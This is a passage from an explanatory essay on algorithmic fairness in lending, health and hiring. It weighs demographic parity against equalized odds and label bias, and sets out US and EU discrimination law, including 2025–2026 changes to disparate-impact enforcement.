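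One way to detect the problem is to compare several possible outcomes before building a predictor. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a measure called AEquity on health care data to compare total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as outcomes. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased outcome. This could keep a hospital from building a biased algorithm, but only if someone has already recorded a better outcome.

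If no better outcome exists, developers can restrict what the predictor learns from the bad one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of risk factors matters in the health-cost case. More information usually helps a predictor, but some features mainly help it reproduce errors. If the bank includes who pays in cash, its predictions match the records better but are worse at identifying who will repay. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes describing each person only by criteria that experts consider relevant to the real outcome. This gives a model fewer ways to learn the bias, but the result then depends on the experts' judgment.

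*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets analysts state their assumptions about the errors more explicitly, by writing them into the model. The method treats the recorded outcome as a biased and noisy version of a fair outcome that nobody observed. An analyst could specify that the bank records a repayer from Q as a defaulter half of the time. The method also handles errors in features. For example, measuring job stability by days worked in the past three years understates the stability of women who took maternity leave.

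Writing the assumption down lets other people dispute it, but it may still be wrong. If the bank assumed that it had mislabeled half of Q's repayers as defaulters when its records were correct, it would expect 60 repayers in Q instead of 30 and might lend to 30 people who would default. The bank could check the assumption by tracing the payments of a random sample of recorded defaulters from each group.

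## Outcomes that are accurate but shaped by injustice

Suppose the bank traces every payment and confirms its records are right that 60 of the 100 applicants in P would repay, and 30 of the 100 in Q. It also learns that the gap began when lenders refused mortgages to the grandparents of the people in Q because of their race. These families never owned houses that could gain value, so the grandchildren have smaller savings, and a lost job more often leads to a missed payment. A perfect predictor again approves 60 people in P and 30 in Q.

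Bargh and colleagues say equalized odds can be used when the real outcome is known, so by their criterion this bank can use it. But even if the bank knows who will repay, repayment may not be a fair standard for a group that earlier lenders made poorer.

### The outcome itself violates parity

Of the 90 applicants who would repay, 60 come from P. The probability that an applicant comes from P is therefore 67% among those who would repay, compared with 50% among all applicants. This means the outcome is not independent of the group, so it violates the condition that demographic parity imposes on decisions. A perfect predictor's predictions match the outcome, so they violate the condition by the same amount.

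Hardt and colleagues' moral premise was that a perfectly accurate predictor can hardly be discriminatory because it represents the actual outcome. This doesn't answer someone who thinks it unfair for access to credit to depend on race because of past injustice, since the outcome depends on race for the same reason. The argument works only for people who already accept that a difference in outcomes justifies the same difference in decisions, which is what the two sides disagree about.

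Explaining a disparity is different from justifying it, but researchers still move quickly from one to the other. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023) notes that independence conflicts with perfect prediction when outcome and group are related, and infers that it is "not an intuitive fairness measure in most cases". It prefers criteria that allow disparities explained by group differences in the real outcome. In Q, the refused mortgages explain the small savings, and the small savings explain the missed payments, but neither fact shows that the people there have a weaker claim to a loan.

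The objection shows that the argument against parity is incomplete, not that its conclusion is false. Heart failure also depends on sex, and nobody wants doctors to diagnose it equally often in men and women. Supporters of parity also need a premise. According to *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, requiring independence reflects either an assumption about how group and outcome are related or a wish for "special intervention" in favor of one group. A supporter who accepts that the records are accurate cannot rely on the assumption and so has to defend the intervention.

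### Räz's defense of parity

Tim Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern, reexamined the arguments of 2012 and 2016 and called the case against parity weak. In one reply, to the examples in which a decision maker satisfies parity but treats people badly within a group, he pointed out that equalized odds and calibration allow the same kind of manipulation. He calls it gerrymandering, which means changing a predictor so that one fairness measure stays the same while another gets worse. For instance, a bank that must approve 24 of the 30 repayers in Q could turn down the six who are single mothers.

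Räz (2023) then proved in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that the remedy Dwork and colleagues had proposed, treating similar people similarly, has this weakness too. Suppose an employer lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4. As long as no two applicants' scores end up further apart than before, the employer still follows the rule. But a group with many members in that range loses more than other groups.

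Gerrymandering is therefore a poor reason to single out parity. However, the reply does not fully answer the 2016 version of the objection, because a bank that selects carefully in P and at random in Q violates equalized odds but can still satisfy parity.

Räz also questions how closely accuracy and fairness go together. He calls equalized odds and sufficiency, the general form of calibration within groups, "conservative" measures. A perfect predictor satisfies both, however unjust the world it predicts. Lawyers have since made a similar point under the name "bias preservation". But no real lender predicts perfectly, and a predictor that becomes more accurate does not necessarily come closer to satisfying either measure. The bank in the post-processing example had this problem when it improved its predictions for P only.

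In 2022, Hertweck and Räz, in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, wrote the criteria in terms of mutual information, I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent. The violation of equalized odds is then

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; Ŷ) + I(Y; Ŷ | A).

The first term on the right is the violation of demographic parity, and the second is the predictor's accuracy. The third, which they call balance, is how much the prediction reveals about the outcome once the group is known. For the perfect predictor that approves 60 people in one group and 30 in the other, the formula gives 0.067 − 0.993 + 0.926 = 0.

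The outcome and the predictions each carry 0.067 bits of information about group membership. Hertweck and Räz call the outcome's information, I(A; Y), the "legacy" term because no change to the predictor can affect it. A perfect predictor passes the whole legacy on to the decisions, so it violates parity by 0.067 bits but does not violate equalized odds or sufficiency. This is a good reason to give parity a distinct role, and *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) cites Räz for the view that using parity may help to reduce historical inequalities.

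Räz thinks that different considerations of fairness have to be balanced, and it is sometimes possible to partly satisfy several criteria at once. When Hertweck and Räz penalized violations of parity while training on three standard data sets, violations of equalized odds also fell, and vice versa. Penalizing violations of sufficiency did not reduce violations of equalized odds. Parikh and colleagues found that enforcing parity on Dutch census data greatly widened the gap in error rates, so the benefit of parity for equalized odds is not dependable. No formula determines how much accuracy the bank should give up to better satisfy a criterion, or how much of one criterion it should give up for another.

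### Women who repay less often

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Reuben Binns, 2019) gives the example of a bank whose history shows that women repay less often than men, for two reasons. The bank's clerks were more lenient with men's deadlines, and more women are single parents, whose expenses are hard to predict.

Suppose the bank's records list 80% of men and 68% of women as having repaid on time, but 5 points of the gap come from the clerks' leniency. After the bank corrects its records, the figure for men is 75% and the gap is 7 points. A perfect predictor of the corrected outcome satisfies equalized odds and reproduces the 7-point gap. Binns observes that calibration also does not treat a gap in repayment as evidence of unfairness that a model should avoid learning.

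If the bank considers the remaining gap unjust, it can reweight its data to bring the groups closer. Or it can follow Dwork and colleagues and account for the injustice in its measure of similarity, so that a single mother counts as similar to a man with a somewhat better record. Either way, a man may complain that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. People often prefer individual fairness because it seems to avoid such complaints, but Binns argues that it loses this advantage once the measure takes social structures into account. The disagreement is then about what caused the gap and who should bear the consequences.

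Hertweck and colleagues trace the case for correcting both parts of the gap to a principle about responsibility. A woman has no control over how the clerks treat men, and little over the social structures that make single parenthood more common among women. If it is unfair for her to be worse off because of the clerks, it seems unfair for her to be worse off because of those structures. Philosophers call the general view luck egalitarianism, which holds that inequalities are just only if they result from people's choices rather than their luck.

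### Potential, ability and measurement

Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage to the framework of Friedler and colleagues to identify where an unjust difference enters. They distinguish the potential people have at birth from the abilities they later develop, an idea they take from the political philosopher John Rawls.

| Stage | In the bank's case |
|---|---|
| Innate potential | P and Q are equal |
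| Realized ability | 60 in P and 30 in Q would repay |
| Measurement | The bank records 60 and 30 |
| Decision | The bank approves 60 and 30 |

Differences that arise between potential and ability are "life's bias", while differences that arise between ability and measurement are measurement bias. The worldview "we're all equal" can therefore mean that people are equal in potential or that they are equal in ability. The applicants in P and Q are equal in potential but not in their present ability to repay, so a bank could believe both that everyone is equal in potential and that its records are correct.

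Life's bias is not always unjust. Reading bedtime stories may raise children's measured intelligence, and may be more common in some cultures than in others. A strict luck egalitarian would object to the resulting gap because children do not choose their parents, but many people would not object. A health service may also spend more on screening a population in which a genetic disease is common. This is unequal treatment, but it makes up for unequal potential. Theories of justice disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians want institutions to offset unequal natural gifts, while Rawls accepts inequalities that reflect natural gifts if social class plays no part and the arrangement benefits the worst-off most.

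These distinctions suggest that parity should be enforced if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias accounts for the difference between them. This rule would require parity for the bank. Hertweck and colleagues consider it the most plausible moral version of the argument for parity, but they reject it because they find the condition neither sufficient nor necessary for enforcing parity.

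### A disorder that pollution makes more common

Their first counterexample is a painful, life-shortening congenital disorder. Everyone starts with the same risk, but exposure to pollution during pregnancy raises it. Discrimination has kept the mothers in one group poor, and they can afford to live only near chemical factories, so the disorder is more common among their children. A costly treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with recurrent migraines. A predictor identifies without error which fetuses will develop the disorder.

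Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 pregnancies in the poorer group are affected and 10 of every 1,000 in the other. The perfect predictor recommends treatment for exactly these pregnancies, which violates demographic parity. If a hospital instead treated 15 of every 1,000 pregnancies in each group, five children in the poorer group would be born with a disorder that the hospital could have prevented, and five healthy children in the other group would get migraines from treatment they didn't need.

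The simple rule requires parity here, because the groups have equal potential and the inequality is plainly unjust. But every child does best under the accurate decision, so Hertweck and colleagues conclude that nobody has even a weak claim against the predictor. This is stronger than saying that accuracy produces the greatest total benefit, because a policy can do that while sacrificing some people for others. The families still have a serious complaint about the pollution and the discrimination.

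### Rescue after a flood

In the second counterexample, which makes the opposite point, a model decides where to send rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other in thinly populated suburbs. A flight to the city is more likely to save someone, so a model that maximizes lives saved makes city residents, say, ten times as likely to be rescued as suburban residents. Hertweck and colleagues suppose that nobody forced either group to live where it does. The groups may live apart because their members mildly prefer neighbors like themselves.

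There is no injustice to correct, but they argue that fairness still requires equal chances, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. Equalized odds would not help much if the outcome is whether a flight succeeds, because it compares flights that would succeed in each group, and most successful flights would be in the city.

They admit that this example is less secure than the first, because equal chances would mean more deaths. They would accept a compromise between equal chances and saving more lives. Still, the example shows that an outcome can be accurately predicted and relevant to the decision without giving anyone a stronger claim, since city residents are no more deserving of rescue because they are easier to save.

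### Whether refusal harms the person refused

The group that suffered the injustice gets more treatment under a perfect predictor of the disorder, but fewer loans under a perfect predictor of repayment. Also, a family that doesn't get the treatment is better off without it, while an applicant who is denied a loan may badly need the money.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, build this difference into the framework. In addition to asking what caused an inequality, they ask what the decision does for the person and what moral claim the person has to it. Their three examples make different assumptions about who benefits.

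| Decision | Effect of a positive decision | Who could object to a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive treatment with severe side effects | Helps the sick, harms the healthy | Nobody |
| Loan | Helps people who repay, harms people who default | Depends on how much a default harms the borrower |
| Job interview | Helps every candidate | Candidates whom injustice made less qualified |

The last column applies the reasoning from the disorder case. The answer is clear for interviews, because a refused candidate always loses something. If a candidate went to worse schools because of discrimination, refusing them an interview based on an accurate prediction of their job performance disadvantages them again.

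Lending is a harder case. Parity at 45 approvals per group would give loans to 15 people in Q who would not repay them. If a default means losing a home and being unable to borrow for years, those 15 would be better off if the bank refused them. Weerts and colleagues warn that enforcing a fairness metric can harm the people it was meant to protect. But an applicant who is better off without an ordinary loan might still have repaid one with lower interest or a pause in payments. The disorder case has no such complication, because the treatment fully prevents what the injustice would have caused.

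Hertweck and colleagues deny that the mixed benefits make their example unusual. They note that admission to an overly demanding university can harm a student, and that parole can harm someone who reoffends and returns to prison with a worse record. That is true, but it means the disorder case is a guide only to decisions where correctly refusing someone is good for them.

Whether a real difference in outcomes justifies treating groups differently can depend on how a prediction is used. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* discusses models that flag students at risk of dropping out, and objects that demographic parity ignores students' actual tendency to drop out. If flagged students get tutoring, parity could leave struggling students of one sex without help. If the university used the prediction to reject applicants, an accurate model would shut out people whose poor schooling had raised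 their risk.

### Answering only for the disparity a predictor adds

A bank could also reply that it was not the one that denied mortgages to applicants' grandparents. Yeom and Tschantz support this kind of reply with their principle that a predictor should not amplify a real gap between groups, which makes its users responsible only for the disparity it adds. They point out that models of physical strength become too inaccurate to be useful if they must select men and women at equal rates.

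Their principle fits a common view of responsibility, but that doesn't show that matching an unjust outcome is fair. They present the principle as a diagnostic tool and as one notion of discrimination among several. They list delayed effects and affirmative action among the topics they don't cover.

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, describes a dispute between those who think an algorithm should predict the world as it is and those who fear that it will perpetuate structural inequality. He doubts that either side will win, because the dispute resembles the one between the political left and right over redistribution.

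Equalized odds already corrects for part of the gap in outcomes between groups. By the selection-gap formula, the bank with true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% turns the 30-point gap in outcomes into an 18-point gap in approvals. McNamara extended this result to rates that are only approximately equal across groups. If each group's rates can differ from those figures by up to a twentieth of their value, the approval gap is at most about 23 points, which is still less than 30.

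People who accept equalized odds therefore already accept some reduction of the gap. But the size of this reduction depends only on the predictor's errors. It is the same whether the gap comes from injustice or from differing interests, and it shrinks to zero as the predictor approaches perfect accuracy.

### Delayed effects

Decisions also change the people they affect. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points. With perfect prediction, only people who will repay get loans, so the average score rises by 45 points in P, where 60 of 100 people repay, and by 22.5 points in Q, where 30 of 100 do. The predictor has added no disparity by Yeom and Tschantz's measure, but the groups' average scores are now 22.5 points further apart, and the next lender will find that wider gap in its data.

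Lydia Liu, Hardt and three colleagues studied such effects in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). They modeled one round of lending to see whether the average score of a disadvantaged group improves, stagnates or declines. The bank and the borrower can break even at different repayment chances. In our lending example, where a default costs the bank six times what a good loan earns, the bank needs a repayment chance of at least 86% to avoid losing money on average. With the score changes above, a borrower gains on average if the chance is above 67%. Loans to people whose chance is between 67% and 86% would therefore help them on average but cost the bank money.

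The following applicants illustrate how this works. The base rates are 60% and 30%, as before.

| Chance of repayment | Share of P | Share of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 12% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 0% | 8% | 40% |

The next table shows what a profit-maximizing bank would do.

| Rule | Approved, P / Q | Average change in score, P | Average change in score, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
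| No constraint | 50% / 10% | +26 | +5 |
| Parity, groups of equal size | 10% / 10% | +5 | +5 |
| Parity, P three times as large as Q | 30% / 30% | +16 | +9 |
| Parity, P twenty times as large as Q | 50% / 50% | +26 | −12 |
| Equal opportunity, P twenty times as large as Q | 50% / 28% | +26 | +9 |

With no constraint, the bank helps both groups but helps P far more, so it widens the unjust gap. Demographic parity improves Q's scores if P is three times as large as Q. If P is twenty times as large, the bank meets parity by lending to bad risks in Q rather than turning away good customers in P, and the resulting defaults lower Q's average score. Equal opportunity avoids that here because the bank can lend to the required share of Q's repayers before it reaches the bad risks.

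Liu and colleagues proved that both criteria can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the circumstances, and can do harm where an unconstrained lender would not. They also found that the criteria help in more cases when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group. Their results support the claim that accurate decisions can prolong an injustice, but they do not justify assuming that parity will shorten it. Their model covers only one round of decisions, so it cannot show what happens over generations.

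Someone other than the bank could pay for loans that help borrowers but lose the bank money. In the example, with 100 people in each group, lending to the 20 people in Q with a 75% chance of repaying would cost the bank 15 times its profit on one good loan. A public guarantee of that amount would raise Q's average gain from 5 points to 9 without taking a loan away from anyone in P. The true positive rates would be 75% in P and 80% in Q, so the result would nearly satisfy equal opportunity, though not demographic parity.

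### Testing where the evidence comes from

Some researchers have recently asked why a prediction is accurate. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, compare two systems that tell the police where to send patrols. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to locate suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more patrols to minority neighborhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and searches, yet the first system seems less fair.

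They argue that equalized odds cannot explain why the system that uses historical records seems worse than the one that uses cameras, because both have higher false positive rates in minority neighborhoods. If the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on historical records, until the two systems had the same false positive rates, the first system would still seem worse. Hellman's later account of "compounding injustice", on which it is wrong to add a new harm to an earlier injustice, does not distinguish the systems either, because segregation and poverty contributed to the crimes that the cameras record as well as to those in the historical data.

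Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage would still show who committed a crime. Past crime locations would mostly stop being informative, because crime would be spread more evenly without segregation and disinvestment. Some locations would still pass the test, such as a busy station that would attract pickpockets in any society. When evidence fails the test, they call for more caution in using it punitively, for instance to send police or restrict someone's liberty. They treat supportive uses separately, such as redesigning streets to make crime harder.

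A bank could apply the same test to its features. If an applicant's neighborhood predicts default only because segregation concentrated poor families there, it fails. The applicant's current debts and income would predict default in a just society too, so they pass, even if people in Q have more debt because of injustice. A predictor can therefore pass the test and still reproduce the entire 30-point gap. The test covers only how a bank reaches its predictions, so someone who thinks the gap itself calls for redress will find it inadequate. Refusing a loan is also not clearly a punishment. And since nobody can observe a world without the injustice, people will disagree about what would predict repayment there.

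### Modeling a world without the injustice

Other researchers try to estimate such a world. In *What Is Fairness?* (2022), Bothmann, Peters and Bischl propose judging people as they would be in a fictitious, normatively desired world where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. One way to approximate this world is to keep each person's rank within their group but replace their values with those of the person at the same rank in the other group. An applicant with the 20th-highest savings in Q would get the savings of the person ranked 20th in P. Later work on *Privilege Scores* compares a person's predictions in the real and fair worlds to measure how much they gain or lose through the protected attribute.

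In such a world, 60 people in each group would repay. With equal base rates, a perfect predictor would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. But the bank lends in the real world, where 30 of those 60 people in Q would default. It would lose 90 units instead of earning 90, the same result as under parity with 60 approvals per group. The estimate is more useful for deciding how much redress someone is owed than for deciding whether to give them an ordinary loan.

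The method also requires a moral judgment about which effects of group membership are unjust. Removing every effect treats all of life's bias as unjust, including any effect of bedtime stories. An analyst who wants to keep some effects must say which ones are acceptable, much as Kilbertus and colleagues require for resolving variables. The estimate then depends on that choice and on a causal model that may be impossible to confirm from the data.

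### Which premise each side rejects

This part of the dispute is about the moral premise that a perfect predictor is not discriminatory because it represents the actual outcome, and about what would follow if that premise were false. Nobody disputes that base rates can differ between groups, or that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when they do.

| Position | What it rejects |
|---|---|
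| Parity as redress, which Binns's case supports | That matching an outcome makes a decision fair even when injustice shaped the outcome |
| Hertweck and colleagues | That an unjust gap always calls for parity, and that parity is justified only when something has gone wrong |
| Yeom and Tschantz | That a predictor must make up for a gap it did not create |
| Critics who cite delayed effects | That a predictor leaves the gap as it found it if its decisions match the outcome |
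| Loi and colleagues | That accuracy or equal error rates can justify a decision whatever evidence it relies on |

Some of these positions are compatible. One can agree with Yeom and Tschantz that the bank is not to blame for the refused mortgages and still think that its lending will affect how large the gap is in twenty years. One can also accept Hertweck and colleagues' disorder case and require parity in job interviews, because a correct refusal benefits the patient but not the candidate. The direct conflict is over whether Q's lower repayment rate, once the bank has measured it correctly, is a sufficient reason to give Q fewer loans. Some people think it is, and others think it isn't because of the refused mortgages.

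## What discrimination law accepts as a reason for unequal results

American law usually allows an employer or lender to select fewer people from one group if the selection serves a legitimate purpose, such as finding people who can do the job. This comes from the law on disparate impact, which determines whether a gap in selection rates needs a justification. Under that law, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A separate rule prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected attribute. This limits how a decision maker may use group membership to close a gap.

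### A gap, a justification and an alternative

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that they violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on employment discrimination, whatever the company had intended. Congress added this rule, known as disparate impact, to the text of Title VII in 1991. In 2015 the Court held that disparate impact claims can also be brought under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending.

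The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for a much narrower rule, describes how a Title VII case proceeds:

1. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
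3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, federal agencies use the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four of them adopted in 1978. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. The rule is for employment, but the bank's figures can illustrate how it works.

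| Predictor | Selection rate, P | Selection rate, Q | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictor | 58% | 28% | 0.48 |
| Perfect predictor | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Equalized odds, with rates of 80% and 20% | 56% | 38% | 0.68 |
| Demographic parity | 45% | 45% | 1.00 |

Only the last predictor passes. To pass, a bank that approves 60 people from P has to approve at least 48 from Q. With these base rates, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds passes only if its false positive rate (the share of non-repayers it approves) is at least 47% of its true positive rate (the share of repayers it approves).

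Failing the four-fifths rule does not establish a violation, because the employer can still justify the practice. Under the Guidelines, the main way to do so is a validation study. One type, criterion-related validation, uses data to show that the selection procedure predicts performance on important parts of the job. The bank's original predictor would do well in such a study, since 80% of the people it approves repay, compared with 18% of those it refuses.

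### How the two criteria compare with the legal test

Demographic parity corresponds to only the first step of this sequence. Yeom and Tschantz describe it as an abstraction of disparate impact that leaves out the exceptions for justified disparities. They consider criteria that use the outcome, including equalized odds, arguably a closer match to the law where accuracy can count as a business necessity. A bank that compares repayers in one group with repayers in another accepts repayment as a reason for approving more people from one group, much as a court does when it accepts job performance as a reason for unequal results.

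The resemblance is limited because a validation study tests whether a procedure predicts the outcome, while equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups. The bank's original predictor clearly predicts repayment but fails equalized odds. The law also accepts reasons other than accuracy, such as cost.

Neither criterion includes a search for an alternative. The purpose of the third step is to find alternatives like the corrected health-cost algorithm, which was fairer and more accurate than the original.

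But the third step would rarely force a bank to adopt equalized odds. In the post-processing example, equalized odds made the bank's decisions less accurate, so the bank could reply that it is a less effective alternative.

Under the legal test, it matters little why people in Q repay less often. In the 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court wanted to protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". A bank that had no part in refusing mortgages to the applicants' grandparents could rely on that principle. The principle is close to Yeom and Tschantz's view that a predictor's users are responsible only for the disparity it adds. Someone who thinks an unjust gap should be redressed would have to seek that redress mainly outside disparate-impact law.

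### Different thresholds for different groups

Post-processing adjusts decisions according to the applicant's group, which is a legal problem even when the purpose is to reduce unfairness. In the earlier example, the people in P whom the bank randomly rejected would have kept their approvals if they had been in Q, so they could complain of disparate treatment. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups equally.

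Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using "different cutoff scores," on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, traces the ban to the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that the Labor Department promoted to employers. Department officials expected employers to avoid the test for fear of disparate-impact suits, so the officials quietly reported each person's percentile within their own racial group. Congress banned the practice with almost no opposition. If a hiring algorithm's score counts as an employment test, which seems likely, group-specific thresholds are illegal in hiring.

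Lending has a similar rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, prohibits creditors from considering race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. A bank that set thresholds by race to satisfy equalized odds would need such an exception.

Statistical accuracy does not excuse different treatment either. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more into a pension plan because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the employer, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not outlive many men. Starr notes that in 2020 the Court also rejected the idea that fairness requires separate standards to make predictions equally accurate, on average, for women and men. That makes it hard to defend post-processing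 as a correction for a predictor that works differently in each group.

Defenders of correction argue that the law should distinguish rules that deepen inequality from rules that reduce it. Starr agrees, but acknowledges that the Supreme Court has moved in the other direction. Developers can also compare how several predictors affect different groups and choose one with a smaller gap, without giving the final predictor anyone's race. Starr's stronger legal argument, made before the Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, was that no constitutional doctrine prohibited this and that antidiscrimination law often requires decision makers to consider such effects.

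*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the main precedent on the other side. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, then discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit. Deborah Hellman, who also defended comparisons of error rates, considers the case unusual because specific people had relied on the exam before the city abandoned it. On that reading, a bank can consider group effects before it adopts a predictor, but has much less freedom to change the results afterwards.

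The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. This could make it illegal to choose one predictor over another because it approves more people from Q. The opinion relies partly on a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, so the question is less settled than the opinion suggests. A developer in the United States who wants to equalize error rates takes less legal risk by collecting better data and improving the predictor for everyone than by setting a separate threshold for each group.

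### Bias preservation in EU law

European Union law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary". The directive does not set a numerical threshold like four fifths.

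Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) that a decision maker who uses equalized odds may have to offer a justification under EU equality law. In their reading, that law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that keep some groups behind as well as treating people alike. They call a fairness criterion "bias preserving" if a predictor that exactly reproduces the outcomes in the data always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" if such a predictor can fail it.

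By this definition, equalized odds is bias preserving and demographic parity is bias transforming. Equalized odds allows a perfect predictor, which Hardt and colleagues presented as an advantage, but this is therefore also the source of the legal concern. A perfect predictor approves a smaller share of Q, which may put people in Q at a particular disadvantage that the bank would have to justify. Passing an equalized-odds test does not justify it, because using the test means assuming that the recorded outcome is an acceptable standard.

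Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming criteria for important decisions about people, particularly conditional demographic disparity, though they do not claim that EU law prohibits equalized odds. Conditional demographic disparity compares each group's share of the acceptances with its share of the rejections, after accounting for factors that may legitimately explain a difference. It resembles the earlier university example, in which researchers compared men and women who had applied to the same program. Somebody still has to decide which factors are legitimate, but that decision is explicit.

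The argument that equalized odds is "bias preserving" is a persuasive warning against treating it as proof of compliance, but the label describes only a perfect predictor. With an imperfect predictor, equalized odds makes the gap in approvals smaller than the gap in repayment. The bank's duty to justify its decisions also arises from the disadvantage they cause, whatever criterion it used to test them, so an unconstrained bank with a larger gap would have more to explain.

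Other researchers' arguments count against a general preference for bias-transforming criteria. In Hertweck and colleagues' example of the congenital disorder, a perfect predictor preserves an unjust difference, yet parity would leave sick children untreated. A hospital could easily justify its decisions under the legal test, but the classification of criteria alone cannot resolve the case. Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues make a broader point in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023). European courts weigh the context and proportionality of each practice, so neither type of criterion can determine whether a decision is lawful.

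If the bank enforces parity by setting a lower threshold for Q, it treats individuals differently by ethnic origin, which may be direct discrimination. EU law permits positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but only within limits. A bias-transforming criterion is therefore easier to use for detecting a disparity than for correcting one automatically.

### Executive Order 14281 and the changes since

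On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order (Federal Register, 2025) directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases and existing court orders. It also tells the Attorney General to begin repealing the disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programs that receive federal money, and to examine whether federal law overrides state rules.

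According to the order, disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination and practically forces businesses to balance their workforces by race. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of the law in *Trump's Executive Order*. The three-step sequence supports the coalition's view because an employer can defend a gap by showing that its practice is related to the job. But the defense can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 pieces of information that the Guidelines call essential for documenting a criterion-related validation study.

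An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so most changes have come through agency rules and guidance. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the same change for schools in July, and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes the health department's final rule.

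The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 9, 2026 goes further, because it concerns Title VII, where Congress itself wrote disparate impact into the law. It concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way of finding practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination. It would change each of the three steps:

| Step | What the opinion requires |
|---|---|
| Gap | Proof that the specific practice caused it, not outside factors |
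| Justification | Only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose |
| Alternative | Proof that it would work equally well, including its cost |

Under this reading, tests, background checks and diploma requirements are presumed to be job-related, so an employer could defend a practice without measuring how well it predicts performance. This reading allows much more inequality than equalized odds does, because a merely rational practice could be lawful even if it made the gap in decisions larger than the gap in outcomes.

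The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Whether courts will apply the same reasoning to Title VII is uncertain. Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other former officials published a response. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long allowed Title VII's two prohibitions to operate together, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

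The opinion does not change Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). An employer can still be sued over a disparate impact, even if the federal government is unlikely to bring the case.

The EEOC has moved quickly to follow the opinion, voting on June 29, 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. According to DirectEmployers (2026), employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on those guidelines to defend actions taken after the rescission, which removes one possible protection for a company that adjusts decisions by group. In October the agency also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

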